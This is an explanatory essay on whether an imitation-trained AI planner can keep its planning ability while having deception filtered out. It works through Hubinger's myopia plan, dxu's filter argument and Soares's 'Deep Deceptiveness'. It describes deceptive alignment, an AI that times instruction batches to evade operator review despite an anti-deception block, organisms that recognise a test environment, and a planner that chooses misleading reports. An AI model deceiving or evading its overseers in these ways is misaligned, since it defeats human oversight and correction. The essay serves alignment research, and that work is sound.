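# Can deception be filtered out of an imitated planner?

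## Planning, deception and imitation: the ideas the argument uses

In imitation learning, developers record what a person does and adjust an artificial intelligence (AI) system until it does much the same. The person being copied is called the target, though a target can also be a group or an idealised process, and the AI is called the imitator. The method interests researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, because the target can be someone people already trust.

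A capable target may know how to mislead people as well as how to get things done, and an imitator may learn both. *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (evhub, 2021), which the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger posted on the AI Alignment Forum in November 2021, defended a plan that relied on imitation. A commenter replied that deception and useful planning come from the same reasoning, and that no simple filter could separate them. A filter here is any rule, objective, training step or data selection meant to remove unwanted strategies and keep the useful ones.

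### Planning and its by-products

Consequentialist planning means choosing the action whose predicted results best serve a goal. Someone catching a train does this when she looks at the traffic, guesses that the bus will take forty minutes instead of twenty-five, and leaves early. In the textbook version, the planner has a utility function U, which scores each possible outcome o, and an estimate P(o | a) of the outcome's probability after action a. For each action, it adds up P(o | a) × U(o) over all the outcomes to get the expected utility, then takes the action with the highest expected utility.

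The formula places no restriction on U. Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" in *The Superintelligent Will* to mean roughly this skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and argues that almost any level of it could be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a very able planner might have counting grains of sand as its only final goal.

The traveller wants to leave early only because it helps her reach a further goal. A course of action taken for this reason is called an instrumental strategy. Instrumental convergence is the claim that the same instrumental strategies help with many different goals. Bostrom gives the example of filing a tax return. People with unrelated aims all file one, because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of nearly all those aims.

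The standard illustration for machines is a chess-playing robot, which Omohundro (2009) describes in *AGI-08 Talk*, given at a conference the year before. A robot that is switched off plays no more chess, so if it can foresee this, it has a reason to prevent it. It also has a reason to acquire more energy and matter, because they would help it play better. Nobody has to design the robot to value survival or resources for this to happen. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), the paper behind the talk, calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. A filter could therefore counteract them, and the later dispute is largely about how much would have to go into one.

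Bostrom gave the idea its general form. He argues that certain instrumental values would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and the acquisition of resources. He does not list deception, but it can be a means to the values he does list. If a machine has reason to stay switched on, and its owners would switch it off if they knew what it was doing, it may do better if they do not find out.

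Several philosophers have disputed the "and so" in that thesis. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that something would help an agent reach its goal from the claim that the agent will pursue it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, adds that pursuing something useful can delay the goal itself. An agent whose only desire is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop to improve its own mind or hoard resources, since the milk would arrive later.

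Gallow then supposes that an agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices this makes more likely than chance. He finds biases towards choices that leave less to luck, preserve the agent's present desires, or open up more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival or resources as such. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also works with randomly generated goals but reaches a conclusion more favourable to the thesis. Power is a convergent instrumental goal in his framework, but in many situations nobody can rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals, so the result is often of little use for prediction. It is more useful for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

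These papers bear on imitation somewhat indirectly, because they ask what a machine with unknown goals would do by default and whether that would be a catastrophe. An imitation target's goals are not random, and the worry about copying one requires only that misleading people is sometimes the option with the best expected result for a capable planner. Thorstad's bank example does suggest, though, that an ordinary person usually holds back because of the other things he cares about, not because he lacks skill at planning.

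### Two senses of deception

People in this debate use the word "deception" for two different things and often slide from one to the other.

Strategic deception is causing someone to believe something false because the false belief serves the deceiver's goal. For example, a man selling a damp house might paint over a stain before a viewing so that the buyer believes the wall is dry and pays his price. It would be an honest mistake if he thought the wall was dry and told the buyer so. An AI system could strategically deceive a customer, a rival or its overseers at any time, however it was trained.

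In deceptive alignment, a model behaves as its trainers want during training so that it can later pursue a different goal. An employee does something similar if she keeps every rule while on probation so that she can do as she likes once she has a permanent contract. The term comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger and colleagues. They consider a trained model that itself searches for actions to serve some goal (a "mesa-optimizer") and suppose that its goal differs from the one that training rewards. Training changes a model that scores badly, so a model that understood this might score well on purpose to protect its own goal from being changed.

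The paper lists conditions that must all hold for this to happen:

1. The model's goal must reach past the current training step, that is, past the next adjustment of its parameters. Without such a goal the model has no stake in what training does to its successors, and it will simply take what it wants now.
2. The model must know that training is selecting it for something, and have some idea what. Otherwise it sees no reason to give up anything in the present, because its later gains seem not to depend on what it does today.
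3. The model must expect the pressure to change to end, either because training stops or because of something the model does itself. If it expected correction for ever, it would gain nothing by waiting.

A toy example in the paper quantifies the incentive to deceive. A robot starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid. Training rewards it for reaching the top left corner, A, but its own goal is to reach the top right corner, B, in as many runs as possible. The first two of its five runs are training, and a wrong move in either permanently changes its goal to A. A robot that heads straight for B therefore gets there only once, while one that goes to A twice and then switches gets to B three times. A robot that knows these rules will therefore go to A until training ends. If only one run followed training, the robot would reach B once either way and would gain nothing by pretending.

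This argument is about incentives, and its example assumes that the robot has full knowledge. The paper warns that showing the conditions are possible does not show that they are likely. Hubinger and colleagues are least sure about the first condition. They do not know when training would favour a goal that extends across parameter updates, and they suggest that the most plausible case is a task that itself requires planning from one episode to the next. The second condition looks easier to meet, because a model that forecasts technology shares might need to read about current AI and could work out its own situation from what it reads. The robot's motive also has some support from Gallow's calculations, which support only one item on Bostrom's list, the preservation of one's present desires.

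Each kind of deception can occur without the other. A deceptively aligned model needs some grasp of the pressure it is under, but the paper does not require it to know that anything in particular is applying that pressure. In principle, it could therefore act aligned without intending to give anyone a false belief. Conversely, an imitator trained to reproduce a confidence trickster can go through training with no hidden purpose, because reproducing the trickster is exactly what its developers asked of it, and then cheat every customer it meets. A measure that reliably prevented deceptive alignment would not stop this imitator from cheating people.

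### Imitation, and a target nobody could run

Suppose developers want a car to drive like a certain taxi driver. They record what she saw and did over thousands of hours, and they build a model that takes in a scene s and assigns a probability π(a | s) to each possible move a. Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the sum of −log π(a | s) over the recorded moves. If she braked at a crossing where the model had given braking a probability of 0.2, that record adds about 1.6 to the sum (with natural logarithms). Once training has raised the probability to 0.9, the same record adds about 0.1. The first stage of training a language model has the same form, with the next fragment of a text in place of the driver's next move.

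The sum does not include the driver's reasons. She may have taken the long way because the bridge was closed, or she may have falsely told her passenger it was closed to get a higher fare. The record of a single trip may look the same in both cases. Over many trips the records differ, for example because she takes the detour only with tourists, and the model that predicts her best has then learned when she cheats. More data and a better fit do not remove this problem, and may well make the model copy her cheating more exactly.

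Edouard Harris, commenting under evhub's post, explained the appeal of imitation with an imaginary person, Bob, who is clever and whom everyone trusts. Nobody can yet copy Bob's brain into a computer, but developers might train a model on his actions. Because the model is software, they could run it far faster than Bob thinks. At a million times his speed, one year would give them the equivalent of a million years of Bob working on their problem.

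A fast Bob still has only Bob's abilities, so alignment researchers have looked for a more capable target to imitate that people would have similar reasons to trust. One they often discuss is Paul Christiano's HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a human receives a question and can ask a machine further questions. The machine answers each one exactly as the same human would if she could also consult the machine. In effect, she asks copies of herself, who can ask further copies, and so on.

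Suppose a woman wants to know where to buy a house. In HCH, she would give each city on her list to a copy of herself, each copy would give neighbourhoods to further copies, and a copy near the bottom would only have to find out whether one street is noisy at night. Proponents hope that her final answer would resemble what she would conclude, by her own standards, with vastly more time. Some researchers see no reason to expect such small pieces of work to add up to one person's long thought, and the question remains open.

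Nobody disputes that running the tree directly would take an enormous amount of labour. If every person in the tree consults ten copies and the tree goes ten levels down, the bottom level alone has ten billion people. At an hour's work each, they would need more than a million years of labour to produce one answer. HCH proper has no fixed depth. evhub argues for imitating the process because the things that might be both safe to copy and strong enough to compete with other AI systems are all too inefficient to run directly. A trained model would only have to produce the final answer that the tree would have given.

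Developers would not need a finished HCH to train on. They can let a human answer questions with the current model's help, train the model to reproduce those answers, and repeat the process with the improved model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) argues that training on this kind of imitative objective should have HCH as its limit. That argument doesn't guarantee anything about a model that stops short of the limit, and the finished model need not work internally like a group of people. According to evhub, it would do powerful optimisation of its own, including reasoning about distant consequences, to work out what HCH would do.

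His plan also required the imitator to be myopic, meaning it would care only about its present action or a short horizon. Myopia is meant to prevent deception. *Open Problems with Myopia* explains that deception can be seen as sacrificing reward now for reward later, a trade that a myopic agent should refuse. It then describes several ways in which such an agent might accept the trade anyway.

If the target plans well and would sometimes deceive people, can anyone build an imitator that keeps the planning but not the deception, without first writing down most of what people care about?

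## The argument that no simple filter will do

In early September 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, discussed the field's prospects in an online chat with invited participants. The published transcript is *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a machine as capable as people across most tasks). Readers repeatedly asked in the comments whether anyone had a coherent story of how alignment could succeed with existing machine learning methods. Hubinger tried to give one in a post on 16 November 2021. Although he also considered himself a pessimist, he thought he could write down a plan whose steps were all hard but faced no fundamental obstacle.

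### The plan

The post has eight steps:

1. Researchers describe a simple, natural class of agents that could do everything people might want from a powerful AI and would never act deceptively. Hubinger's best guess was a myopic agent that cares only about its next action.
2. They develop a way to tell whether a given model belongs to this class. It only has to work on models that are not already deceptive.
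3. They find a training procedure that keeps a model in the class once it is there. The model might carry out this training itself, using the tools from step 2.
4. They use the same tools to steer a model into the class very early in training, before it is able to deceive anyone.
5. Steps 3 and 4 then work like a proof by induction. The model starts in the class and no later training takes it out, so developers can train it for any task they like.
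6. They test the model on many examples and retrain it where it fails. Since the model is not pretending, good behaviour in the tests is real evidence of good behaviour in similar situations.
7. The leading AI laboratory adopts the method and the others copy it, much as they copied large language models.
8. The resulting systems help to design their successors, and help to end the period in which some small laboratory could still build a misaligned AI.

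Hubinger guessed that step 2 would be the hardest, followed by step 7. Yudkowsky replied that the hard one was step 1, and compared it to belling the cat, the fable in which the mice all agree that a bell on the cat would be useful but none of them can put it on. To him, the other seven steps read like a list of things to do once the bell was in place. He asked how a myopic system could design, for example, a molecular-scale machine that has to work in the physical world for hours or days. Hubinger was surprised, because he expected step 1 to be one of the easiest.

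He answered that myopia, as he used the word, limits an agent's goals but not how far ahead it can think. The imitator would have an action-only objective, meaning a goal defined on its output and not on the effects of that output. It would think about the machine's days of work to find HCH's answer, but its goal would not depend on how the machine turned out.

### dxu's comment

The commenter dxu did not think this met the objection. Suppose the process that the model copies plans far ahead and is potentially unsafe. Then, dxu argued, a myopic model either misses the part of the process that makes it useful, or reproduces that part in full and is no safer than the original. Hubinger replied that the myopic model would be safer because it wouldn't be deceptive, and asked how a myopic agent would come to deceive anyone.

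The filter argument was dxu's answer to that question. It runs as follows:

1. If the target would deceive people in some circumstances, and the imitator copies it closely enough, then the imitator will deceive them in those circumstances too.
2. If the imitator does not copy the target closely enough to pick up its deception, then very probably it has not picked up the target's power to plan either.
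3. Deception, like every other instrumental strategy, arises from consequentialist reasoning, and nobody can cleanly separate the two. By default, whatever removes one removes the other.
4. The distinction between wanted and unwanted instrumental strategies is not a natural one. It is closely bound up with human concepts and human values.
5. A filter that draws this distinction must be about as complex as the distinction is, and that makes it as complex as the whole alignment problem.
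6. Simple filters, including myopia, therefore do not suffice.

dxu wrote this argument, though people sometimes treat it as Yudkowsky's. In a note at the start of the comment, dxu explains that it speaks for a mental model of Yudkowsky, and that dxu does not necessarily endorse or reject the claims. dxu also says that the further the conversation moved from things Yudkowsky had discussed, the more dxu had to guess, so the claims might belong to neither of them. Yudkowsky did endorse, in one word, another commenter's summary of his view, that plans which succeed in bringing about chosen, far-reaching results must come from reasoning about far-reaching results. Someone could accept that claim about where planning has to happen without believing anything about filters.

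The comment also concedes that the tie between deception and planning may be breakable, and that some sufficiently clever method might remove deception and leave planning intact. It argues only that no simple method will produce an honest imitator of a dishonest planner. This would still be a serious problem for Hubinger, whose first step requires a *simple* class of agents. He thought that training tends to favour models with short descriptions, so the more complex the description of the wanted model, the harder it is to build a training process that finds it.

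The premises are more hedged than the conclusion. The second premise is qualified with "very likely" and the third with "by default", but the comment's conclusion is that simple filters "definitely" do not suffice. If the argument justifies "definitely", it does so through the fourth and fifth premises.

### A faithful copy of a dishonest target

Hubinger called the first premise obviously true and said that the remedy was to imitate something that would not deceive. The premise is nearly true by definition, since "closely enough" means closely enough to include the lies. But dxu starts with a target that would have an *incentive* to deceive and then speaks of the target's deceptive *behaviour*, and a target can have the incentive without acting on it. In Thorstad's example, he would have profited from robbing a bank but would not have done it. An imitator copies what the target does, so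 a target that often has reason to lie but never lies would give it no lies to copy.

For a target that does lie, a small calculation shows how imitation training treats a filter. Suppose that a salesman sometimes lies when a customer asks about a fault and cannot check the answer. He lies in 30% of these situations and tells the truth in the other 70%. An imitator that gives lying a probability of q has an expected log loss in each such situation of

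L(q) = −0.3 ln q − 0.7 ln(1 − q).

The result is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

| Probability the imitator gives to lying | Expected log loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 |
| 30% | 0.611 |
| 15% | 0.683 |
| 5% | 0.935 |
| 1% | 1.389 |

The imitator's loss is lowest when it lies exactly 30% of the time, as the salesman does, and rises if it lies more or less often. Some loss remains even at 30%, because a perfect imitator still cannot predict whether he will lie in a given situation. If a filter brings the imitator down to 5%, its loss rises by 0.324 nats per situation, and further training on the same records will push it back towards 30%. Over ten such situations, the 30% imitator will typically give the records about 25 times the probability that the 5% imitator does. An imitator that ruled out lying altogether would have an infinite loss the first time the salesman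 lied.

The same objective also rewards an imitator for learning *when* he lies, as with the taxi driver and her tourists. Suppose half of these customers bring a friend who knows about houses, and he lies to 5% of them and to 55% of the rest, which is still 30% overall. An imitator that takes the friend into account can lower its expected loss from 0.611 to 0.443 by learning that he lies when he is unlikely to get caught.

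The strength of the objective's push depends on how common the situations are. If they make up one record in a thousand, the move from 30% to 5% raises the average loss over all the records by about 0.0003 nats, which a developer would probably not notice in the overall figure. A working filter would therefore barely reduce measured performance, but the overall figure would also look much the same if the filter had failed.

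Developers can outweigh the pull, for example by adding a penalty proportional to the probability of lying. To make a 5% probability of lying the imitator's best choice, the penalty would have to be about 5.3 nats times that probability. The number is easy to work out, but the penalty has to fall only on lies, so someone or something has to tell them apart from honest answers. The first premise doesn't cover how hard that is.

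Faithful copying also preserves good behaviour. If the salesman never lied, loss would be lowest when the imitator lied 0% of the time, and training would push it towards honesty just as strongly. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher in the thread, gave a rough general version of this point: an AI that imitates humans is at least as safe as the humans it imitates. He added that the argument holds at full strength only if the AI does the kind of work those humans would actually have done and imitates them correctly.

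Myopia may never have been meant to deal with a lying salesman. The salesman's imitator, like the confidence trickster's, is dishonest without being deceptively aligned. *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a later talk, also draws this distinction. In his restatement of the plan, Harris described myopia as a way to stop the copying process from adding deception of its own, while leaving the copy of Bob as much of a planner as Bob was. If he was right, myopia will not remove a target's lies, but Hubinger was not relying on it to do so. However, the post promises agents that will never act deceptively without saying which kind of deception it means, so dxu had some reason to read it more broadly.

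### Copies that are not faithful

Log loss is a sum over many situations, so imitators with the same total can be wrong about different things. The second premise leaves out this difference. Under it, copies vary only in overall quality, and a good imitator gets both the planning and the lies while a poor one gets neither.

Suppose there are 1,000 recorded situations and the salesman is tempted to lie in ten of them. One imitator matches him perfectly in the other 990 but gives lying a probability of 5% in the ten. Its total loss is about 3.2 nats worse than a perfect copy's. Another imitator matches his lying exactly but is about 0.003 nats worse in each of the other 990 situations, which adds up to the same total. The first would be a good and fairly honest salesman, while the second would be slightly clumsier and lie as often as the original. The definition of imperfect copying therefore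 does not imply that an imitator that loses the lies also loses the planning, so the second premise needs support from the third.

The third premise does supply part of one. To decide which customers to call and what price to ask, the salesman has to predict what they believe and what would change their minds, and he can use the same predictions to work out which false belief would get him a sale. As dxu says, an imitator that could not make these predictions would be worse at both honest selling and lying. An imitator that could make them but still told the truth about the fault would lose only the sales that depended on the lie. The comment does not rule this imitator out, since its claim is only that you do not get one by default.

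That is an empirical guess about how learned models fail, and it may be right or wrong. A model with limited capacity tends to learn common behaviour before rare behaviour, so if the lies are rare, it might learn the ordinary planning and miss them. But the salesman's cleverest plans may be just as rare, and the model might miss those too. Nor would a model that missed the lies necessarily be honest, because it would have to rely on what it had learned about him in general, which might be that he says whatever will make a sale.

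Errors can also remove the planning but leave the deception in place. The taxi driver who tells tourists that the bridge is closed may have worked out long ago that this earns her more money. A crude imitator could learn to say the same thing to tourists without understanding why she says it, and its passengers would still overpay.

A bad imitator can even be a very strong planner. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes an agent that means to imitate humans, sees one of them buying paperclips, infers that humans tend to acquire paperclips, and sets about turning the universe into them. The agent fails as an imitator but can still plan well, because its planning ability did not come from the person it watched. Hubinger's imitator would also do its own planning, so it might guess wrong about HCH and still be very capable. This counts against the second premise but doesn't help Hubinger much,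 because myopia, as the same essay notes, does not make an agent's guesses more accurate.

Yudkowsky's own objection to imitation was closer to the paperclip case than to dxu's second premise. In reply to Harris's story about Bob, he wrote that nobody would get a copy of Bob good enough to do unlimited work until many years after the world had otherwise ended. The copies people could make would be imperfect, he said, and would kill you if they scaled up to do vast amounts of work. Harris took this to mean that the copying is a larger risk than Bob's character, even if the errors are random, and Yudkowsky said this was closer to his view.

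Small errors could matter at that scale. Suppose that in every million hours of work, the copy makes one grave misjudgement that Bob would not have made. It would still be far more reliable than any person. But at 2,000 working hours a year, a million years of work comes to two billion hours, and the copy would make about 2,000 such misjudgements. Yudkowsky added that enough strange and complicated work would break the real Bob as well, though he expected schemes like HCH to fail long before that point.

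dxu argued that an imperfect copy would probably be too weak to be useful, while Yudkowsky argued that it would be strong enough to be fatal. They could both be right about different amounts of error, but a filter for deception would not answer Yudkowsky's objection, because a copy can make a disastrous mistake without misleading anyone. Hubinger accepted that objection to plain imitation. He wrote that if you train a model to behave like Bob and have no other guarantee about it, you have probably got a model with some other goal that happens to produce Bob-like behaviour, and it might not be safe even to train. He thought the inspection and guided training in the later steps of his plan would address this problem.

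### The premise that carries the most weight

The claim that a *simple* filter cannot remove the deception depends on the fourth and fifth premises. dxu could accept that the second premise is false, and that some possible imitator plans as well as the salesman and never lies, without weakening the argument much, because dxu already allows that a clever enough method might produce one. The third premise doesn't establish the claim either, since it is only that the separation will not happen by itself.

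The fourth shifts the subject slightly, from deception to "unwanted" instrumental behaviour, and dxu treats deception as Hubinger's name for the same thing. But a planner could buy up a town's water just before a drought without telling anyone anything false. You have to know what the townspeople need to see that this is unwanted, whereas you may be able to tell that the salesman is lying about a damp wall just from what he believes about it and what he is trying to make the buyer believe. Filtering out deception might therefore be easier than filtering out everything people would object to. It might not be much easier, because people welcome some deceptions, such as those involved in a surprise party, and a filter that had to allow them would have to use some information about what people value.

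The argument depends most on its fifth premise, because someone can accept the first four and still avoid the conclusion by denying it. The comment supports this premise only with the fourth, and moves from a filter of "similar" complexity to one of "identical" complexity in a parenthesis, without further argument. But a filter could be an overapproximation, a simpler rule that forbids everything unwanted and some useful things too. A developer might accept losing surprise parties in order to prevent fraud. A capable imitator may also have already learned what a lie is by predicting people who tell them, and then the filter would only have to pick out that concept. If dxu is right about complexity despite these possibilities, myopia fails as a filter whatever one thinks about copying. If not, the first four premises show only that making an honest imitator of a dishonest planner takes some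 extra work.

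## How deception arises from general planning

The amount of extra work needed to make an honest imitator of a dishonest planner depends on how deception and planning are connected. dxu asserted in a comment that the connection is deep but did not describe it. Others in the thread described some of it, and a 2023 essay and the comments under it added more detail.

### What a far-reaching plan requires

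In a comment on Hubinger's post, TekhneMakre read Yudkowsky as positing a kind of conservation law, under which an AI must have reasoned about distant results if its plans would succeed in bringing about distant results that somebody specifically chose. Yudkowsky endorsed this summary. Hubinger also agreed with it, but did not think it counted against his proposal.

The word "chosen" matters because a dropped match can burn down a barn ten miles away without any planning, but nobody could rely on dropped matches to burn down that barn and no other. The commenter TurnTrout argued for the principle roughly as follows. Suppose a man wants to be sure of reaching a shop, and either of the two roads to it might be closed. He has to act differently depending on which road is closed, so his planning must respond to that difference. An ambitious plan could meet many obstacles, including people who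 try to stop it, and whatever carries it out reliably must respond to each one.

However, not all of the reasoning has to happen inside the AI. Donald Hobson, another commenter, imagined engineers who use a computer only to search through every arrangement of 100 atoms in a box one nanometre wide. They look for the arrangement that best transfers torque, run similar searches for a tiny logic gate, and then copy an existing microprocessor design using the gates they find. The engineers do all the long-range planning. This doesn't help someone who wants an imitator of HCH, or of the trustworthy Bob, to produce the whole plan.

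The principle also doesn't mention lying. TekhneMakre tried to connect the two in three steps. A system that solves far-reaching problems will by default reason about far-reaching consequences, a system that reasons about them will by default come to value some of them, and a system that values them is almost certainly deceptive. Hubinger agreed that a system able to reason about distant consequences would by default come to pursue some of them, but not that it must. He added that the first step of his plan was only to work out what a safe agent could look like, not what training would usually produce. TekhneMakre replied that consequentialist reasoning is very close to malign planning in the space of possible algorithms, so it would be very unnatural to get one without the other. Neither of them had a way to measure that distance, and they didn't resolve the disagreement.

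### Four reports to a reviewer

A small example illustrates the last of TekhneMakre's steps, from valuing a result to deceiving people. Suppose a planner has a project with a fault. The planner earns 10 points if a reviewer approves the project and nothing if she does not, and it can send her one of four reports.

| Report | Chance of approval | Expected points |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: describes the fault plainly | 60% | 6 |
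| False: states that there is no fault | 90% | 9 |
| Misleading: uses only true sentences, arranged so that she infers there is no fault | 85% | 8.5 |
| Timed: describes the fault on the last page and arrives just before her deadline, so that she approves without getting that far | 80% | 8 |

The planner compares four numbers and sends the false report because that option has the largest. It has no preference for lying in itself, and its goal doesn't refer to the reviewer's beliefs.

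If the developers ban false sentences, the planner sends the misleading report instead, which scores half a point less but leaves the reviewer with the same false belief. If they also ban misleading arrangements, it waits until she is in a hurry. It sends the honest report only after they ban the timed one too, and only because the table lists no other plan. In general, the bans must cover every deceptive plan worth more than 6 points. One unforeseen trick that works 61% of the time is enough to defeat them, and a more capable planner will find more such tricks. The developers can't ban every plan worth more than 6 points, because that would also stop the planner from repairing the fault and saying so, which might win approval 95% of the time.

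As with the salesman, removing the planner's ability to deceive would do other damage, because the planner needs the same predictions about the reviewer to write a good honest report as it does to deceive.

### A block on deceptive thoughts

Bans of this kind apply to finished plans. Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at the time, which Yudkowsky co-founded, argues in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) that training an AI out of the thoughts that lead to such plans runs into the same difficulty. He makes his case with an invented story, which he calls fanciful and unlikely. He expects that a real AI's reasoning would be stranger and much less like a person's.

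In the story, a young AGI is trying to design a bacterium with a diamond-like shell, and it sends instructions for experiments to a laboratory staffed by people. Its developers have trained it against deception, which has given it an internal block that shuts down any line of thought that looks like the start of a deceptive plan.

The AI checks an unusually long batch of instructions with a general trick that has recently worked well, which is to simplify the plan in various ways and look for flaws in the simplified versions. In doing so, it finds from its records that the laboratory takes longer to start work on long batches, and that the delay grows faster than the length. Extrapolating, it finds a chance of more than 1% that this batch will lock up the laboratory for 200 years. In fact, the delays occur because the operators read long batches before letting them through, and they reject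 many of them. The AI doesn't remember the rejected batches, because its developers did not let it learn from interruptions. It also can't work out the explanation, because the block shuts down any thought about getting past the operators' review.

The block does not affect the AI's general habit of working on any obstacle it meets. One process tries to shorten the batch and makes little progress. Another looks for the cause of the delays and finds that unfamiliar instructions make them longer, and that they also vary with the style of the operators' questions that day. The next step would be to think about the operators, but the block stops it. A monitoring process finds that a promising line of work has stalled for no visible reason and restarts it, but the work stalls again.

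The monitoring process then tries another general technique, translating the problem into an abstract form and solving it there. It represents the problem as a network of points joined by weighted lines, with one state marked as the goal. The AI has used such networks before for strategy games and for routing traffic through computer networks. Here, some of the points stand for operators, and some of the weights for how carefully each operator checks the AI's work. The AI searches the network and finds that it should wait for a particular weekday and send the long batch after about a dozen much smaller ones. The block doesn't activate, because it has never had to work on abstract networks. If the developers extended the block to cover such networks, they might make the AI worse at games and routing.

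As with the report that arrives just before the reviewer's deadline, no step towards the solution involved a thought about misleading anyone, and each trick is useful for honest work. Soares concludes that training cannot delete deceptiveness as if it were a simple property of thoughts, because it is a fact about the world that the AI would achieve its immediate goals better by getting round the operators, and a general problem-solver is good at finding and using such facts. He has compared this with trying to stop an AI from learning that the Earth is round. Giving it flat-earth pamphlets might work for a while, but an AI that has learned trigonometry for other purposes can eventually calculate the curvature from the lengths of shadows in two Egyptian cities.

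He thinks gradual training might not give developers any warning. The general tricks can improve slowly on harmless problems for a long time, then produce a deception the first time the AI combines them in a certain way. If he is right, the good behaviour of a less capable AI is weak evidence that a more capable one will behave well.

### How much the story shows

Something similar has happened in a system that could not think. Around 2000 the computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms that copied themselves and evolved. To keep them from evolving to copy themselves faster, he paused the simulation after each mutation, measured the mutant's speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment, stop copying themselves there and resume outside it. When he made the test harder to recognise,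 they evolved to speed up at random, so some still got through. They had no deceptive thoughts that anyone could have found and blocked. Ofria solved the problem by watching the main simulation and removing organisms as soon as they sped up there. This measured what he cared about directly, but copying speed is much easier to measure than whether an operator has been misled.

Soares's story shows that a block can fail without any part of the AI setting out to defeat it, but not how often this would happen. Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, asked why an AI in this position would arrive at a translation into networks and not at something far more mundane. Soares thought this was a fair question. He claims more generally that an AI organised differently would have some other weak point, because any useful set of mental tools can be combined in many ways and each combination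 is another chance to find that deception is useful. The developers would therefore have to be lucky or thorough every time. This seems plausible and gives a reason to expect weak points, but it doesn't prove that every real system has one.

There is also some evidence that trained dispositions can survive a change of form. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* points out that models trained to follow instructions in narrow areas, such as answering questions in English, also followed instructions in other languages and in programming. Its explanation is that the models already had the concept of following instructions from earlier training, so they needed little further data. If a model already has a concept of deception, a block tied to that concept might carry over to new settings in the same way, perhaps even to a network whose points stand for people. However, following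 instructions in French did not interfere with anything else these models were trying to achieve. In Soares's story, the AI keeps searching until it finds a form of the problem in which the block fails, so the block has to hold in the worst case, not just a typical one.

Soares sees at least two ways out. The first is to ensure that deception doesn't benefit the AI, so that however hard it thought about whether to deceive its operators, it would correctly conclude that it should not. In the reviewer example, the developers might add an audit and penalise the planner for any deception it finds. The expected penalty would have to exceed 3 points for the false report, 2.5 for the misleading one and 2 for the timed one. If the audit caught only one misleading report in five, the penalty would have to exceed 12.5 points, which is more than the project is worth. If the audit never recognised the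 misleading report as deceptive, no penalty would deter the planner from writing it. Soares has said elsewhere that removing the benefit of deception in all cases is as hard as the alignment problem itself.

The other option is to ensure that the AI never combines its skills in a way that lets it find and exploit the advantages of deception. He thinks this is what people have in mind when they expect honesty to be easy to train. He does not rule it out, but he thinks developers would need to understand the AI's mind far better than they expect to. They would probably have to approve the subjects it may think about, get an alert whenever a new combination of ideas made success look much more likely, and have many competent people review those alerts.

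### Honesty as one of the planner's goals

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who works on AI designed along the lines of the human brain, replied that the block on deception in this example was bound to fail if the AI was intelligent enough. The AI used its intelligence to pursue the one goal it endorsed on reflection, solving the engineering problem, and had no such goal of being honest or helpful. If it also wanted to be honest, about as strongly, it would use its intelligence for that too. It might search its plans for subtle ways they could mislead someone and be glad to find one in time, or think of clearer ways to explain itself to its supervisor.

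Byrnes gave an example of a rational agent that keeps two goals in balance, without one eventually pushing out the other. Its utility function is log(A) + log(B), where A and B are the amounts it achieves of two different things. Suppose the agent has a fixed amount of time and what it achieves is proportional to the time it spends. If it spends a share t on A and the rest on B, then log(t) + log(1 − t) is highest when t is one half. As either share approaches zero, the total falls without limit. The agent therefore has no reason to remove its interest in B, because its later self would then neglect B and do very badly by its present standard. Byrnes meant the example only to prove that such a balance can exist.

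Maximising log(A) + log(B) is the same as maximising A × B, so we can also apply it to the four reports. Let A be the expected points and B an honesty score between 0 and 1. The honest report has an honesty score of 1 and a product of 6. If the planner gives the false report an honesty score of 0.1, its product is only 0.9, so the planner rejects it. But the timed report beats the honest one if its honesty score is above 0.75. A planner might well give it 0.8, because every sentence is true and the fault appears on the last page. The product would then be 6.4, and the planner would mislead the reviewer even though it sincerely valued honesty as it understood the word. A stable balance is therefore not enough, because the planner's idea of honesty also has to match the reviewer's in cases where a difference between them would let a misleading report score higher.

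Byrnes did not claim to know how to give an AI such a goal. He thought that if developers penalised an AI for acting on deceptive motives and rewarded it for acting on helpful ones, it might or might not come to endorse being helpful. Similarly, people find eating ice cream rewarding, but some embrace the desire for it while others try to resist it.

He did describe a way punishment could lead to an endorsed goal. A person who burns her hand on a stove comes to dislike the thought of touching it. Because wanting to touch the stove makes her more likely to touch it, she also comes to dislike the thought of wanting to, which gives her a desire about her own desires.

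dxu replied, and this time was not only speaking for a mental model of somebody else. Touching a stove is a single, easily recognised event, while deception takes many forms. In practice, dxu expected, developers would write some simple tests for deception and penalise whatever matched them, which would leave the AI with a set of reflexes. To turn these into a goal, the AI would have to work out what the reflexes were about. It would therefore have to do what the AI in Soares's story does, which is to notice that something is interfering with its thinking and investigate. By then it would also have its engineering goal, and dxu thought it more likely to treat the reflexes as obstacles to get round than as information about what it should value.

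Byrnes objected that the desire for honesty and the desire to do the engineering seemed to get in each other's way equally, so he did not see why engineering should have a built-in advantage. Which one prevails might depend on which is stronger or which the AI acquired first. dxu answered that the two would come from different kinds of training. The reward would mostly describe a concrete result to achieve, with penalties for a large and irregular class of ways to achieve it. The AI would learn strategies from pursuing the result and reflexes from the penalties, and the strategies were more likely to survive once it reflected on itself. dxu also doubted that any feasible number of examples would teach the AI the boundaries of the penalized class.

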